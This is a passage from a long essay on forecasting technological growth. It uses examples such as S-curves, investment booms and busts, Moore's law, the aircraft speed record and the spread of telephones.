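Their main example is the electric car. Better Place and Tesla both bet on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built its business around existing batteries, which drivers would swap at stations, and sold fewer than 1,500 cars before its liquidation in 2013. Tesla started with an expensive roadster and kept working on the technology, and battery costs fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. Better Place had attracted more than $1 billion, so a promising successor can draw heavy investment that does little to improve it.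 Gans and colleagues add that early success with limited exploration can weaken a company's incentive to explore further.

Investment also can't produce a successor that physics doesn't allow, and strong demand may not be enough even where there is room to improve. By 2006 even Ayres, who helped make envelopes popular, doubted that exponential growth would continue. He found that the efficiency of turning fuel into useful work had improved most before 1970 and more slowly since. He blamed a mixture of exhausted easy options, rigid institutions and bad regulation, and expected further slowing "barring a miracle". This is a difficult case for the investment argument because the oil shocks of the 1970s had created an unusually strong incentive to find something better.

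Steady growth may come from inventors continually combining ideas rather than from a few large waves. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report that performance usually improves exponentially, at rates between 3% and 65% a year depending on the field. In their model, each new idea can be combined with others to make more, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially. The possible combinations would run out if science didn't keep adding new basic ideas.

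In this model, fields improve at different speeds partly because their components interact to different degrees. If changing one part of a machine disrupts many others, engineers can use fewer new ideas. If the model is right, a smooth record is not evidence of stacked S-curves, and forecasters should worry less about the next big generation of technology than about whether new ideas keep coming.

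### Long plateaus and sudden jumps

Marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis challenged the smooth S-curve on different grounds. Their 2005 article, *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, tracked 14 technologies in four markets to test the standard account, in which a new technology starts below the old one, rises along an S-curve, overtakes it once and stays ahead.

They defined a technology by its scientific principle, regardless of its performance, because they thought earlier work had relied on circular definitions. If a new generation is defined as whatever outperforms the old one, every new generation will outperform the old one. Inkjet and laser printing count as separate technologies because they put marks on paper in physically different ways, while better materials or a new layout within inkjet printing are improvements to the same technology. To track performance,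 they used a main measure that mattered to buyers in each market, such as the resolution of a printer.

The results contradicted a single S-curve. Technologies went through long periods without improvement and then improved sharply, often more than once. The performance curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed several times and sometimes not at all. In electric lighting, for example, Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then improved enough after almost 20 years to retake the lead. A forecaster who assumed during the plateau that gas-discharge lamps had reached their limit would have been wrong.

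Such mistakes can be self-fulfilling. If managers read a plateau as the top of an S-curve and cut research, the technology may well stop improving. Sood and Tellis (2004) asked whether the curve was a "strategic law or self-fulfilling prophecy" in the subtitle of *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*, an earlier working paper on 23 technologies. This possibility reverses the investment argument, because moving money to a successor reduces the old technology's chance of a second jump.

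Some of the steps may come from the way companies sell products. Printer makers tend to offer round resolutions, such as 300, 600 and 1,200 dots per inch, even if their engineers make progress every month. Any series that records the best product on sale will also stay flat between releases. But sales practices could hardly explain a gap of almost 20 years, and they don't explain why rivals regain the lead.

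Steps and stacked S-curves are essentially the same shape. If the waves in the worked example took four years instead of ten to go from 10% to 90%, with the same ten-year spacing, total performance would rise by about 3% a year between years 33 and 35 and by about 70% a year between years 38 and 40. The chart would look like a staircase. Sood and Tellis's definition also makes a staircase likely, because a single scientific principle can include many changes in parts and design, each with its own small S-curve. Their evidence counts strongly against one S-curve per technology, but much less against a stack of them.

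The important disagreement is about timing. Suppose tenfold jumps arrive at random, once every ten years on average, instead of on a fixed schedule. The expected number of jumps is the same, but any given decade has a 37% chance of having none. Over 30 years, a regular stack produces a thousandfold improvement, while random jumps have a 20% chance of producing a tenfold improvement or less and an 18% chance of producing a hundred-thousandfold improvement or more.

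If waves arrive on a regular schedule, a ten-year plateau means that the next one is overdue and that something may have gone wrong. Such plateaus are common when waves arrive at random, and they don't change the odds for the following decade. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, later built a forecasting model, Step And Wait, around this pattern of jumps and pauses.

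## The case for overshoot and collapse

Spending on a technology can boom and crash even while its use climbs smoothly toward a ceiling. John Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000) sets out the standard explanation from system dynamics, the study of how delays and feedback shape growth. The University of Leeds' *Delay, Overshoot And Oscillation* follows Sterman in explaining that when a quantity's growth slows too late, it passes its limit before turning back.

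In an industry, the delay is mostly construction time. Companies order factories, cables or power stations for the demand they expect when the work is done, which may be years away. Until then, existing facilities stay busy and prices stay high, so managers keep ordering. Once the new capacity arrives, its owners can rarely get their money back by closing it, so they run it for whatever it will earn and the glut lasts.

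### A worked boom and bust

Suppose demand for a service follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 units, a speed r of 0.5 and a midpoint in year 10. Capacity takes two years to build and never wears out. Each year the builders assume that demand will keep growing at last year's rate, so the demand they expect two years ahead is

F(t + 2) = D(t) × [D(t)/D(t − 1)]²

where D is actual demand. They subtract the capacity they will already have next year and order the difference, or nothing if they will have enough.

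In year 9, for example, demand is 378, up 40.4% from 269 in year 8. Two more years at that rate would bring it to 744 in year 11. The builders will have 585 units in year 10, so they order another 159. Demand in year 11 is only 622.

| Year | Demand | Capacity | Orders | Orders with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 182 | 194 | 133 | 109 |
| 8 | 269 | 294 | 157 | 122 |
| 9 | 378 | 427 | 159 | 122 |
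| 10 | 500 | 585 | 133 | 109 |
| 11 | 622 | 744 | 88 | 87 |
| 12 | 731 | 877 | 44 | 63 |
| 13 | 818 | 965 | 14 | 43 |
| 14 | 881 | 1,008 | 0 | 28 |

Capacity is 1% above demand in year 3 and 20% above it by year 12. Orders peak in year 9 and reach zero in year 14, while demand more than doubles. A forecaster looking only at orders would see a boom and a collapse, while usage figures alone would show an ordinary S-curve.

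The last column shows what builders would order if they knew future demand exactly. Their orders still fall by 77% between years 9 and 14, because orders, like first-time purchases, follow the slope of the demand curve. So most of the crash in this example would have happened even without forecasting mistakes. If 5% of capacity wore out each year, orders would fall from a peak of 189 to about 46 rather than to zero, then settle near 50, all for replacement.

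The overshoot is sensitive to the delay. With a four-year delay, builders have to extrapolate twice as far, and excess capacity peaks at 79% of demand instead of 20%. Capacity ends up at 1,538 units, although demand never exceeds 1,000. Builders stop ordering in year 11, when demand is only 62% of its ceiling.

Rivalry makes the overshoot worse. Suppose several companies each plan to take customers from the others, so that their combined plans add up to 20% more than the forecast. Even with the two-year delay, capacity is then 44% above demand in year 12 and stays 23% above the ceiling. O'Reilly's *Strategic Modelling and Business Dynamics*, a system dynamics textbook, describes how revenue levels off while costs keep rising, and profits drop sharply.

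### Pauses and true collapse

The path after an overshoot depends on whether the overshoot lowers the ceiling. If the ceiling is fixed, the system oscillates around it. Builders stop ordering until demand catches up or old plant wears out, and then start again. The pause may be long enough to bankrupt many of them. A glut can even raise the ceiling, since owners of idle capacity tend to cut prices, and lower prices attract new uses.

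Overshoot causes a true collapse only if it damages whatever supports the growth. The University of Leeds' *Delay, Overshoot And Collapse* gives the example of a herd that grows too large, destroys its grassland and starves. A pasture that once fed 1,000 animals might then feed only 300, so the herd can't settle back at its old limit.

Companies can collapse like this too. *Limits to Growth*, by isee systems, lists the deer of St. Matthew Island alongside People Express, an airline whose customers multiplied faster than its staff, and America Online, which signed up far more subscribers than it could serve and then lost many of them. In both businesses, growth presumably ruined the service that had attracted customers. But air travel and internet use kept growing, so these cases don't show that a whole technology can collapse.

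Most technologies have no obvious equivalent of the pasture. A boom might use up a scarce fuel, public trust or lenders' patience, but building too many computers does not reduce people's need for computing. When use of a technology falls permanently, the usual cause is a better substitute, as with sailing ships. Overshoot is therefore a much more plausible model for investment series than for adoption series, and it has little to do with performance.

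### Installation, crash and deployment

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argued that a crash is a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. In her account, investors turn to new technologies when an older set runs out of profitable opportunities. They can move their money more easily than established companies can change their habits. An "installation" period of two or three turbulent decades follows, in which start-ups compete, many fail, and a few make fortunes.

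The fortunes attract more money than good projects can absorb. Investors start buying shares to resell quickly instead of to collect dividends, a bubble forms, and it bursts. If governments then restrain finance, control of investment passes to companies that invest for the longer term, and the benefits spread over two or three decades of steadier "deployment".

Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, adds that the bubble may be useful because it funds new networks. A network often has to reach nearly everywhere before it becomes profitable, so investors must spend heavily early and wait a long time for returns. Patient investors might refuse, but speculators who expect to sell within months are willing to invest. The crash ruins many of them, but the network remains in place.

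The same paper lists five revolutions. The last column below is the gap between the invention that started each one and the crash.

| Start | Main technologies | Bubble | Crash | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Mechanized industry, canals | Canals | 1793 | 22 |
| 1829 | Steam, railways | Railways | 1847 | 18 |
| 1875 | Steel, heavy engineering | Several, in global infrastructure | 1890–93 | 15–18 |
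| 1908 | Cars, oil, mass production | The 1920s stock boom | 1929 | 21 |
| 1971 | Computing, telecommunications | Internet, then finance | 2000 and 2007–08 | 29 and 36–37 |

Five cases picked in hindsight can't establish a law, and the fit is looser than it looks in the table. The third revolution had no single bubble, and its crashes came in countries such as Argentina and Australia, far from the industrial centers. The fifth had two crashes. Perez explains that the first, in 2000, put little pressure on politicians to regulate finance because losses fell mostly on Nasdaq technology shares and low interest rates cut the recession short.

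That is plausible, but Perez has had to adjust the theory as events went on. According to the technology newsletter Stratechery, her 2002 book treated the dot-com crash as the turning point, but in 2019 she compared the present to the 1930s and said the golden age had not yet come. *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, one of her later papers, makes the length of the wait depend on how well governments respond. A forecast with no fixed date is nearly impossible to refute. The theory may still be right that speculators finance networks that careful investors would not, but it can't predict when a crash or a recovery will come.

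The theory's prediction also depends on whether AI counts as a separate revolution. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes Perez's view that AI is a development within the computing revolution, possibly its third leap after the microprocessor and the internet. A lecture by Perez (2025) still places AI within that revolution, whose golden age is overdue on this view. Someone who treats AI as a sixth revolution would use the same theory to predict a new installation period and a new crash.

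### Share prices that crash because a technology succeeds

Perez regards bubbles as mostly irrational. Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) shows that share prices could rise and fall in the same way even if every investor were rational.

Their explanation starts with how uncertainty about growth can raise a company's value. A company with an even chance of growing by 10% a year for 20 years or not growing at all ends up, on average, 3.9 times its present size. A company certain to grow by 5% a year ends up 2.7 times its present size. Because growth compounds, the fast-growing outcome exceeds the steady one by more than the no-growth outcome falls short of it. A young company with uncertain prospects can therefore be worth a lot before it has earned much.

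This holds while the new technology is a small part of the economy, because investors can spread their money and a failure would hardly affect their total wealth. If the technology does well, the rest of the economy becomes more likely to adopt it. Everyone's income would then depend on how productive the technology is, a risk nobody can diversify away. Investors demand a higher return for bearing that risk, so they pay less today for the same expected profits.

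Good news about the technology therefore pushes its share prices in both directions. At first the prospect of higher profits matters more and prices rise. As wide adoption approaches, the added risk matters more and prices fall. The equations give the size of this second effect at the moment of decision. Take two technologies with almost identical prospects, one barely good enough for the whole economy to adopt and the other barely not. The first one's shares sell at

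exp(−γA²s²)

times the price of the second one's, where γ is investors' aversion to risk, s is the remaining uncertainty about the productivity gain, and A grows with the time over which the gain would accumulate. Greater uncertainty means a deeper fall.

Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of such an economy, with parameters that gave a new technology about a 2% chance of wide adoption. In the histories where the technology was widely adopted, the average ratio of share price to book value (what a company's accounts say its assets are worth) rose and then dropped by 2.9 over five years. In 5% of these histories, it dropped by more than 7.8. The average ratio drifted down slightly in the histories without wide adoption.

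Investors in the model never expect the fall. They don't know which of the possible histories they are in, and they earn a fair return on average across all of them. The boom and bust appear only when a historian looks back at just the technologies that succeeded. So even a perfect record of bubbles in past revolutions would not have enabled anyone to sell at the top.

The two economists tested the model on American railroads from 1830 to 1861 and on the internet from 1992 to 2005, and it fit both fairly well. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq index became twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market, as should happen if the risk was becoming harder to diversify. Its volatility tripled, and American productivity growth sped up after 2002. However, they dated the decisive moments, 1857 and 2002, largely from the behavior of the shares, so the test is not fully independent of the model.

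Perez also has evidence of irrationality. At the peak, Nasdaq shares sold on average for more than 200 times earnings, against about 30 times on the New York Stock Exchange. The profits of non-financial companies were roughly flat from 1996 to 2000 while share prices soared. The price-earnings ratios don't prove irrationality, because the rational model also predicts high prices for companies with low profits and uncertain futures. Flat profits across the economy are harder for that model to explain, but they don't rule it out, since the expected gains lay in the future.

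The rational model also leaves out construction, so it can explain why shares fell but not why companies laid more cable than anyone would use for years. The worked example above explains idle capacity without involving a stock market. Both processes could easily happen at once, which is one reason to track share prices and physical investment separately.

### The hype cycle

The best-known version of boom and bust is the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle", which has five phases. A breakthrough gets people talking, and expectations climb to a peak, then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when the technology disappoints early users. Expectations recover gradually as people learn what the technology is good for, then reach a plateau.

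The hype cycle plots expectations, so it doesn't contradict the S-curve of adoption or performance. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) presented it as a supplement to those curves, which show little about a technology's early years. Much of the peak and trough can pass before many people have adopted the technology. Expectations still affect growth because they help determine how much investors will spend.

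Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for evidence of the cycle in Gartner's technology reports and found inconsistencies in them. They still suggested that researchers could add peaks, disappointments and recoveries to existing life-cycle models, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, a 2024 column in The Economist, traced technologies through Gartner's yearly charts, extending work by the investor Michael Mullany. Perhaps a fifth went from excitement through a trough of despondency to wide adoption. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten did not recover. Together, these rough figures imply that about half the technologies never entered a trough. Cloud computing, for example, grew steadily without euphoria or a bust.

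These numbers are rough because Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgment. The sample also mixes major technologies with minor ones that were briefly fashionable, so six in ten is probably too pessimistic for anything that already has many uses. But the sample includes failures, which Perez's five revolutions exclude by design. A technology in a trough may not recover as railways and the internet did.

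The count also depends on its end date. According to the same column, AI attracted great excitement in the 1960s and went through "winters" of low funding and interest in the 1970s and 1990s. A similar count in 2000 might well have listed AI among the technologies that never came back.

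## Performance records: chips kept improving, aircraft speed stopped

Computer chips and aircraft both improved through a series of generations, and engineers in both fields repeatedly ran into limits. Chip makers have so far got past every limit on the number of transistors they can fit on a chip. Aircraft designers got past the limits of the propeller by building jets, but the speed record for jets has stood since 1976. Under the envelope argument, growth should have continued in both cases, so comparing them helps explain why successors arrive in only some cases.

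### Moore's two predictions

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. Moore drew a line through just five data points (Laws, 2015, *Moore's Law@50*). The number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and had most recently reached 50 to 60 (*Moore on Moore*, an article in the newsletter The Chip Letter). Ten more doublings would multiply that number by 1,024, so Moore predicted as many as 65,000 components by 1975.

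Moore's forecast was about cost. A chip with few components wastes packaging and handling, while a chip with too many is likely to contain a fatal defect. Each component is cheapest at some number in between, and Moore predicted how that number would grow. Other insiders' forecasts varied widely. A year earlier, Harry Knowles of Westinghouse had predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer (the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips) by 1974, which Moore thought was ridiculous. Burg and Ausubel mention a 1964 forecast by Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments that turned out far too low.

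In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, reported that the industry had matched his projection. He attributed the gains to smaller components, larger chips and what he called "device and circuit cleverness", which mostly meant removing wasted space and accounted for a surprisingly large share. Wasted space can only be removed once, and Moore now expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

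The second prediction has held for much longer than the ten years he meant it to cover. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. The table doubles that count every two years and compares the results with figures from Laws and, for 2024, from the article *Neuromorphic engineering*.

| Year | Two-year doubling | Actual chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 9.4 million | Nearly 5 million |
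| 2010 | 1.7 billion | More than 1 billion |
| 2015 | 9.6 billion | More than 9 billion |
| 2024 | 218 billion | About 200 billion |

If the yearly doubling of 1965 had continued, chips would have reached 68 billion components by 1995. Moore's first forecast used the right type of curve, and its rate was right for a decade, but anyone who kept using that rate would soon have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

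Part of this success came from planning. Mollick (2006) describes how Moore's prediction became a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Intel's former chief executive Craig Barrett called it "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into". The Chip Letter describes a cycle in which better chips create a bigger market, the market pays for research and new factories, and those produce better chips. Because Moore had published a pace, equipment suppliers and customers could prepare for the next generation of chips before it existed.

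Each cycle costs more than the last. According to a rule often called Moore's second law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or about 19% a year. Transistors per chip quadruple over the same four years, so if a factory makes as many chips as before, its cost per transistor halves. But the industry's sales have to grow by about 19% a year, or factories will take up a rising share of revenue. The industry has partly avoided this problem because most companies have stopped making leading-edge chips. More than twenty made them in the early 2000s, and only three do now.

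### Six waves in chip density

A chip's transistor count can rise because the transistors get smaller or because the chip gets bigger. Burg and Ausubel found that the area of leading chips doubled every 8.3 years, so they studied density, the number of transistors per square millimeter. They used the densest Fairchild or Intel product of each year from 1959 to 2013. Intel stopped publishing the necessary figures in 2014.

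The three models compared are Moore's law with one change in growth rate, a sum of two logistic curves, and a sum of six. In the first, density doubles every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months afterward. Lower scores are better in both columns below, and AICc is the score that penalizes extra parameters.

| Model | Root-mean-square error | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential with one change of rate | 0.071 | −26 |
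| Two logistic waves | 0.034 | −40 |
| Six logistic waves | 0.008 | −46 |

Statisticians compare two models' scores by raising e to half the difference. By this measure, the two-wave model is about 1,100 times better supported than the exponential, and the six-wave model is about 20 times better supported than the two-wave model. The exponential also missed systematically, with every figure after 1999 well above its line.

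In the six-wave fit, density rose at least tenfold in about six years of each wave, then hardly grew for three years or more.

| Midpoint of wave | Years from 10% to 90% | Ceiling, transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | 18 |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 350 |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 |
| 1999 | 4.9 | About 600,000 |
| 2008 | 9.5 | About 9 million |

The last two ceilings come from the confidence intervals in the paper, because the printed estimates fall outside them and look like misprints.

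Across these waves, the ceiling rose about 500,000-fold in the 42 years between the first and last midpoints. That is nearly 19 doublings, or one every 2.2 years. The rounder figure of tenfold every nine years implies a doubling every 2.7 years, close to the 33 months of the exponential model. During the six-year climbs, density doubled every 1.8 years or faster. A forecaster with only three or four years of data could have concluded that Moore's law was speeding up or that it was over, depending on which part of a wave the data covered.

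The evidence for exactly six waves is weaker than the scores suggest. Burg and Ausubel estimated eighteen constants from at most 55 yearly figures. To get starting values, they searched for sharp rises followed by several nearly level years. This method favored a staircase pattern, as does any record of the best product on sale. They tentatively matched most of the waves to inventions, such as the metal-oxide transistor, sold from 1964, and deep-ultraviolet lithography (printing circuits with light), which entered production in the 1990s.

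They also drew a larger S-curve through the six midpoints and forecast that miniaturization might saturate after one or two more waves, the next of which was due. Something like that wave has arrived, though not at Intel. Nvidia's H100 processor of 2022, made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters, or 98 million per square millimeter, about eleven times the sixth ceiling. A graphics processor isn't strictly comparable with Intel's chips, but a tenfold increase in nine years is what the earlier waves would suggest.

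### The end of clock-speed growth

Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, grew for decades and then almost stopped. Intel's processors went from 0.74 million steps a second in 1971 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. In 2024 the company's fastest chip could briefly reach 6.2 billion, compared with the roughly 670 billion it would have reached at the old rate.

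The cause was heat. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage times the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 of its length and width, so that twice as many fit in the same area. Capacitance and voltage can each fall by the same factor, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, so a chip with twice as many transistors can run faster without getting hotter.

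This arrangement, called Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, ended around 2006. At lower voltages, too much current leaks through transistors that should be off. With constant voltage, power per transistor is 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power. Designers stopped pursuing faster clocks and put several processor cores on each chip instead. Even at a constant clock speed, a chip's power rises by 1.4 times per generation, which is one reason parts of some chips have to stay switched off.

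Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) note in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* that the trend in clock frequency ended while other measures of the same chips kept improving. So one measure of a technology can level off in an S-curve while another keeps growing exponentially. Software that could use many cores kept getting faster, while software that had to run one step at a time gained much less.

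Growth in transistor density itself has slowed. TSMC began volume production of its "2-nanometer" chips in late 2025, and advertises about 15% more transistors per unit area than in the previous generation. (The name no longer corresponds to the size of any part.) Manufacturers compensate by joining several pieces of silicon. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on one piece, while its 2026 Rubin processor has 336 billion on two. From the H100 to Rubin, transistors per processor doubled every 1.9 years, in line with Moore's law, but transistors per piece doubled only every 3.7 years. The pieces can't get much bigger, because they are already close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once.

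In September 2022, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called Moore's law dead and Intel's Pat Gelsinger called it alive and well. They could disagree because joining pieces of silicon keeps the transistor count rising but does less to make each transistor cheaper, and Moore originally had falling cost in mind.

### The airspeed record

The table gives a selection of official speed records for aircraft that take off under their own power.

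| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed, km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Propeller | 41 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Propeller | 204 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C | Propeller | 429 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Propeller | 709 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| 1953 | F-100 Super Sabre | Jet | 1,215 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 |
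| 1958 | F-104 Starfighter | Jet | 2,260 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12 | Jet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

Two stacked S-curves fit the aircraft speed record fairly well. The first, for propeller aircraft, levels off at about 800 km/h. It reached 10% of that ceiling around 1910, half in the early 1920s and 90% in the mid-1930s. The second, for jets, adds about 2,700 km/h. It reached its midpoint around 1958 and took about 15 years to go from 10% to 90%. The two midpoints are about 35 years apart. If a third curve had followed at the same interval, it would have reached its midpoint in the early 1990s.

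The growth rates gave little warning that aircraft speed would stop rising. The speed record rose by about 1.4% a year between 1934 and 1939, when propellers were close to their limit, and by about 6.5% a year between 1945 and 1965. It then rose by 0.5% a year until 1976 and not at all in the next fifty years. In 1965, a forecaster could have pointed out that a new kind of engine had ended the last slowdown. Extending the 1945 to 1965 trend to 2026 gives about 155,000 km/h, nearly four times the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

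Rockets and scramjets were possible successors, but neither led to an aircraft that anyone could use routinely. The rocket-powered X-15, launched from a bomber at altitude, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. In 2004 NASA's unpiloted X-43A flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound for about ten seconds, using a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air.

### Drag, heat and the market for speed

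Propellers limit an aircraft's speed because their blade tips move faster than the aircraft and lose efficiency as they approach the speed of sound. Jets avoid that problem but still face drag. At a given height, drag grows roughly with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it with the cube, so flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power. A fast aircraft can reduce drag by climbing into thinner air, as the SR-71 did, but its engines and wings also need air to work.

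Heat is harder to escape. Air that an aircraft brings to rest, as at the tip of the nose, reaches a temperature of about

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At cruising heights T is about 217 K, or −56 °C. At Mach 0.85, the speed of an ordinary airliner, T₀ is about −25 °C. It is 117 °C at Mach 2, 415 °C at the SR-71's record of about Mach 3.3, and over 1,000 °C at Mach 5. Ordinary aluminum alloys weaken during long exposure to temperatures much above 120 °C, which is why Concorde's designers stopped near Mach 2 and Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium. The air entering a jet engine heats up in the same way, leaving less room to add heat before the turbine fails.

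All this makes every further increase in speed expensive, though it doesn't rule out a Mach 5 aircraft in principle. By the 1960s, the most willing buyers were also finding alternatives to faster aircraft. The US Air Force had wanted fast bombers and reconnaissance planes, but ballistic missiles could deliver a warhead much faster than any bomber, and satellites could photograph a country without risking a pilot.

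Airlines were the other possible buyers. Concorde, developed jointly by Britain and France, entered service in 1976. It cruised at about 2,180 km/h and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours instead of seven or more. At cruising speed, its wings produced only about 7 units of lift for each unit of drag, while those of a Boeing 747 produced about 17. Concorde's tanks held about 119,500 liters, enough to carry 100 passengers some 7,200 km, so it used 16.6 liters per seat for every 100 km. By the same calculation, an early 747 used about 6 liters.

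Fares were correspondingly high, and the market was small. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, which left mainly ocean routes. Oil prices jumped the same year. Airlines had taken out options on more than 70 Concordes, but only the British and French national airlines acquired any, 14 in total. The last one retired in 2003. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban. Boom Supersonic, the best-known start-up in the field, plans an airliner that would cruise at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde.

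For most of the history of chips, each new generation gave customers more transistors and made each one cheaper, so sales grew and paid for the next generation. Concorde gave passengers more speed, but at a much higher cost per seat, and it sold too few tickets to fund a successor. Chips also had far more room to improve before reaching physical limits. Burg and Ausubel cite estimates that the ultimate limits on integrated circuits lie many orders of magnitude beyond current manufacturing.

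Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80% of 1967 forecasts for computers and communications were right, compared with under about half in every other field. He gives a similar explanation, crediting steadily improving capabilities and falling costs, which were already visible in 1967 and made further innovation cheaper. Clock speed is an exception, since it stopped rising despite enormous demand for faster computers.

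### The Air Force's speed curve of 1953

According to an often repeated story, US Air Force officers plotted the history of transport speed in 1953 and found that the curve pointed to orbital speed within a few years. The story goes back to G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer. Stine attributed the curve to members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, an excerpt from an article that Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, dates to May 1961. Stine wrote that they drew the curve to persuade people that spaceflight was coming, and that it predicted orbital speed late in 1957 and escape speed soon afterward.

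Both predictions were right. Sputnik reached orbit in October 1957, and the Soviet probe Luna 1 escaped Earth's gravity in January 1959. But Stine was writing after these events, and no copy of the 1953 chart has turned up. His story is plausible. *Science and the Air Force* (Komons 1966) dates the office's founding to October 1951, so it existed by 1953. Stine also worked closely with William O. Davis, a former chief of the office, and could have heard about the chart from him. Still, the story rests on one man's account, and hindsight may have led him to describe a closer match with 1957 than the chart showed.

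Stine made the envelope argument years before Kurzweil. He started with walking at 4 miles per hour and went on to horses, ships, trains, aircraft and rockets. He noticed that the speed of each device rose sharply and then leveled off, while each new device set off another rise. Stine's curve was superexponential, and he extended it to near-infinite speed for piloted vehicles by 1982.

A simple equation shows how a curve can reach infinity on a particular date:

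y = C/(T − t)

Here C is a constant and T is the fatal date, when the curve becomes infinite. The growth rate is 1/(T − t), so it is 5% a year when 20 years remain, 20% when five remain and 100% when one remains. A hyperbolic curve like this one must stop fitting the data before T, whereas an exponential curve gets very large but is finite on every date.

Piloted speed stopped following Stine's curve in the 1960s. He correctly expected people to reach orbital speed in 1961. Astronauts on Apollo 10 reached about 39,900 km/h in 1969, and nobody has gone much faster since. Another curve he extended implied that by 1981 every individual would control as much energy as the sun produces. From a third, he suggested that by 1970 a computer might have four billion circuits, his estimate for the human brain. Computing did grow fast, but this was still decades too early for a single chip.

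Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, blames the method of joining four or five quite different histories into one line. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the part of the curve that predicted correctly. The forecast for 1957 was easier to meet because rockets already existed in 1953. German V-2s had flown at over 5,000 km/h during the war, and the long-range missiles then under study would need to go nearly as fast as a satellite. Engineers only had to finish a machine they broadly understood. The forecast for 1982 required a new kind of propulsion, and Stine admitted that he had no idea what it would be, but he took the curve as evidence that a breakthrough must be coming.

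In the short run, the curve was more accurate than many experts' forecasts. According to the editor's introduction to Stine's article, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted soon after Sputnik that a piloted rocket would reach space by 1968 and that a trip to the Moon would follow around 2000. *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion and put the first piloted satellite between 1970 and 1980. By January 1960 the magazine had changed its forecast to the end of 1961, with a Moon landing between 1967 and 1969, and it was right about both. Its sources by then knew which rockets were flying and what governments were paying for, which was better evidence than caution or a trend line.

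### What kept growing in aviation

People flew more and more even though aircraft had stopped getting faster. A Boeing 787 cruises no faster than the jets of the late 1950s. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, an average increase of 5.6% a year. Rising incomes and cheaper tickets drove most of this growth, and neither depended on higher speeds. Passenger numbers fell by about 60% in 2020 because of the pandemic, but by 2024 they had passed their 2019 level.

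Fuel efficiency also kept improving, though much more slowly than chips. The average new airliner of 2019 burned about 40% less fuel per passenger-kilometer than its counterpart of 1970, an improvement of about 1% a year. Much of this came from engines with larger fans. An engine that moves twice as much air and speeds it up half as much produces the same thrust while putting half as much kinetic energy into the air. Airlines pay for fuel on every flight, so they had a steady reason to buy each small improvement.

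These engines also made it harder to return to supersonic travel. A large fan works well at subsonic speeds but creates too much drag above the speed of sound, so half a century of progress in airliner engines did little to make faster airliners cheaper.

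## Telecommunications: how telephones and mobile phones spread

Forecasters repeatedly set the ceiling for mobile phones too low, and few allowed for the fall in fixed lines. Yet a country has only so many people who could want a telephone, so telephone adoption should be easier to forecast than transistor counts or aircraft speeds, whose limits nobody knew in advance.

### Fixed lines, mobile phones and the internet

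The fixed telephone spread slowly. In the United States, 35% of homes had one in 1920 and about 41% in 1930. The share fell to 31% in 1933, during the Depression, and didn't reach 90% until around 1970. Worldwide, according to ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025), fixed lines peaked in 2006 at 19 for every 100 people. (The ITU, or International Telecommunication Union, is the United Nations agency for digital technologies.)

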